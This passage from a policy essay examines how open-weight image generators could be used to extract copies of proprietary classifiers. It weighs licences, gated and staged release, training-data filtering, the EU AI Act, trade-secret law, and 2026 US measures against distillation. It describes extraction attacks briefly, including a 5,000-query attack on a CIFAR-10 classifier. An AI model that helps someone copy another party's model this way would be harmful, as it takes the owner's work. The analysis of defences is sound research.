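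The developer of a specialised generator should probably share the duty. The developer knows what the model can draw that earlier ones could not, while owners of exposed classifiers may not hear about it until after the release. Before releasing the model, the developer could run an extraction test and warn the makers of similar classifiers, just as security researchers often report a software flaw to the vendor before publishing it.

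### Could a licence forbid it?

Many open-weight models come with licences that restrict what people may do with them. These are the clauses in some well-known licences that come closest to covering extraction:

| Licence | Relevant restriction | Does it cover copying a classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 | No use that "violates any applicable national, federal, state, local or international law" | Only if the copying is already illegal |
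| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | No use of outputs to create or improve a "foundational generative AI model" | No |
| FLUX.1 dev | No use of outputs to train a model "that is competitive with" FLUX.1 dev | No |
| Llama 2 | No use of outputs "to improve any other large language model" | No |
| Llama's acceptable-use policy | No action that "infringes, misappropriates, or otherwise violates any third-party rights" | Perhaps, if the copying violates the owner's rights |

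The clauses about outputs protect the licensor's own business. Stability AI doesn't want people to use Stable Diffusion's pictures to build a rival generator, but a classifier of satellite photographs wouldn't compete with it. Meta dropped its ban on using Llama's outputs to improve other language models with Llama 3.1, and instead requires anyone who distributes a model trained on those outputs to put "Llama" at the start of its name. The broader clauses forbid extraction only where it already breaks a law or violates someone's rights.

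A developer could add a licence clause that forbids using the outputs to copy another company's model without permission. This might deter businesses whose lawyers review licences. But Kapoor and colleagues warn that restrictions on use are hard to enforce and easy for malicious people to ignore. The developer never sees the generated images. The classifier's owner does, but isn't a party to the licence and would usually have no right to sue under it. An attacker could also choose FLUX.1 schnell, whose Apache licence doesn't restrict use.

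### Gates, stages and filters

Developers can also control who gets the weights and when. Under gated access, people must apply before they can download a model. In a staged release, the developer gives access to a few testers first and to larger groups later. Tse and colleagues cite the language model GLM-5.3 as an example. Its developer, Z.AI, first let selected security partners evaluate it, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI also co-wrote the framework that presents this release as a good example.

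Neither gated access nor staged release can stop an attack that uses generated pictures of dogs while older generators remain available. Gating access to a chest X-ray generator could help more, because it would keep out casual attackers. But the most likely attacker is a rival medical-imaging company, which could give a very good reason for wanting access. One leak would also defeat the gate, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. Staged release gives the developer and the owners of exposed classifiers time to test the generator before the release becomes irreversible.

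Filtering removes unwanted material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples can prevent malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, although it may also weaken useful abilities. Filtering works best when the harmful material is a small and separate part of the data. To prevent attacks on dog classifiers, a developer would have to remove images of dogs, and the model would then not learn to generate dogs for legitimate uses either.

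The attack on the retina classifier suggests that filtering medical images out of a general generator's training data would make it less useful against medical classifiers, since Stable Diffusion drew retinas badly and Stealix had little advantage over CIFAR-10 photographs. But filtering would also hurt medical researchers, and it would defeat the purpose of a generator built to draw tissue. Attackers could still fine-tune a filtered generator on public scans or send those scans directly to the classifier. Tse and colleagues note that filtering has a similar weakness for language models, which can use dangerous information that a user supplies even if they never learned it in training.

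### What do public bodies say?

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, published a report on open weights in July 2024. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the NTIA found that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but advised the government to build the capacity to monitor open models and act if they became more dangerous. The report's main chapters covered public safety, geopolitics, effects on society, and competition and research; none was about using open models to copy other models.

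The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further in favour of openness, encouraging developers to publish weights but leaving the decision to them. Its section on open models doesn't mention extraction as a reason for caution.

The section on open weights in Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* doesn't mention copying a model through queries, but it covers two related risks. One is that malicious people may be able to use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, which resembles making adversarial examples on a surrogate. The other is the theft of closed models, by which it means breaking into a company's computers and taking the weights.

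*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a general dilemma in which publishing the weights of some models might enable serious misuse, while keeping others closed might hold back open science or concentrate power. Tse and colleagues propose a framework in which a model moves from a green zone (full release) to a yellow zone (restricted release) or a red zone (no release) as its risks grow. They do not include extraction among the misuse risks they identify, and their framework covers general-purpose models near the frontier, so most image generators would fall outside it.

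Z.AI is one of the companies that the US agencies accuse of distilling American models, so it had a reason to leave extraction out. The omission is not very suspicious, though, because the other documents cover extraction just as little and have no such connection. They focus on harms such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a copied land-use classifier is a much smaller problem.

Gomes is an exception, listing extraction and distillation among five main threats connected with open-weight models. He suggests running models in protected hardware that hides the weights even from the machine's operator. This would help against someone trying to steal the weights, but not against an attacker who sends pictures and reads the answers like any other customer. His other remedies include watermarks, registers of where models came from, and legal liability for unauthorised extraction. None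 of his remedies would limit the publication of weights, and he argues against such limits.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers from some documentation duties if they publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence. They lose this exemption if the model poses a "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. According to Gomes, the European Commission uses a lower figure, 10^23 operations, as a sign that a model that generates text, images or video is general-purpose.

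Stable Diffusion 1 probably falls below both figures. An A100 GPU can perform at most 312 trillion relevant operations per second, so 150,000 hours at full speed would be about 1.7 × 10^23 operations. Training usually achieves perhaps 30% to 40% of that speed, which gives 5 to 7 × 10^22. The Act's compute thresholds are therefore a very weak indicator of extraction risk. A small generator of tissue images could matter more to the owner of a tissue classifier than a huge model that can generate anything except tissue.

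Article 15 of the Act is more directly relevant because it requires high-risk AI systems, which include many medical ones, to have suitable protection against attacks that exploit weaknesses specific to AI. The attacks it lists include adversarial examples, tampering with training data and "confidentiality attacks". It doesn't mention extraction by name, but a court or regulator could reasonably count it as a confidentiality attack, especially if the copy revealed something about patients' data. The duty falls on the provider of the high-risk system, and the article doesn't require the developer of an image generator to consider how its images might be used against someone else's classifier.

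### Contracts and trade secrets

An owner who discovers a copy can try to sue for breach of contract. Many services forbid customers to train competing models on the service's answers, and such a term applies whether the customer sent photographs or AI-generated images. But a contract normally binds only those who agreed to it, so if the copier sells the copy to another company, the owner may have no contract with the buyer. The owner may also struggle to identify a customer who used a false name, or to enforce a judgment abroad.

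Trade-secret law can apply to people who never signed a contract, but in the United States the owner has to show that those people used improper means. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, reverse engineering is not improper, and an attacker could argue that training a copy on a model's public answers is a form of reverse engineering. The owner could reply that using false accounts is misrepresentation, which the Act lists as improper.

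The American case of Compulife Software v. Newman suggests that scale matters too. The defendants used a program to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that taking so many quotes could be misappropriation of a trade secret, even though anyone could look up a single quote. An owner might make the same argument about a classifier's answers. But the class-name attack on CIFAR-10 used only 5,000 queries, which a court might find much less persuasive.

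The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, is poorly suited to cases against paying customers who have permission to use the service. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't break this law merely by misusing information they are allowed to obtain. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) thinks neither it nor the Defend Trade Secrets Act is likely to be enough against large-scale extraction backed by a foreign state.

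### Government action in 2026

The American government began to act on distillation in April 2026, after the accusations against Chinese laboratories. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the White House science office issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, on 23 April, signed by its director, Michael Kratsios. InfoCom's *Η Ουάσιγκτον κατηγορεί την Κίνα για εκστρατείες κλοπής τεχνολογίας* (2026) reports that the government plans to tell AI companies about attackers' tactics, help them coordinate, and develop good defensive practices with them, and that it is considering ways to hold the attackers accountable. InfoCom presents these measures as part of the 2025 Action Plan's aim of preventing rivals from profiting from American investment. The same plan encouraged developers to publish weights, so the administration evidently saw no conflict between the two aims.

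IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that the memorandum should add specific accountability measures and a policy on how distillation relates to access to advanced chips. China has rejected the accusations, and Martindale reports that it has promised countermeasures if the United States uses the accusations to contain Chinese AI.

Congress has been considering a bill, H.R. 8283, since 15 April. According to its official title, the bill is meant to stop foreign adversaries from extracting key technical features of "closed-source, American-owned" models (U.S. Congress, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, says it would require an assessment of such attacks and create a public list of those responsible. The government could then impose sanctions on them or restrict their access to American technology by putting them on the Commerce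 Department's Entity List.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April. It had apparently not become law by 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged the government to pass it.

As described, these measures would not limit the release of an image generator. They also wouldn't help a company if a domestic competitor copied its satellite-image classifier, since they target foreign attackers. They could affect researchers, however. The Center for Data Innovation supports action against large-scale extraction but wants Congress to amend the bill to avoid discouraging legitimate research.
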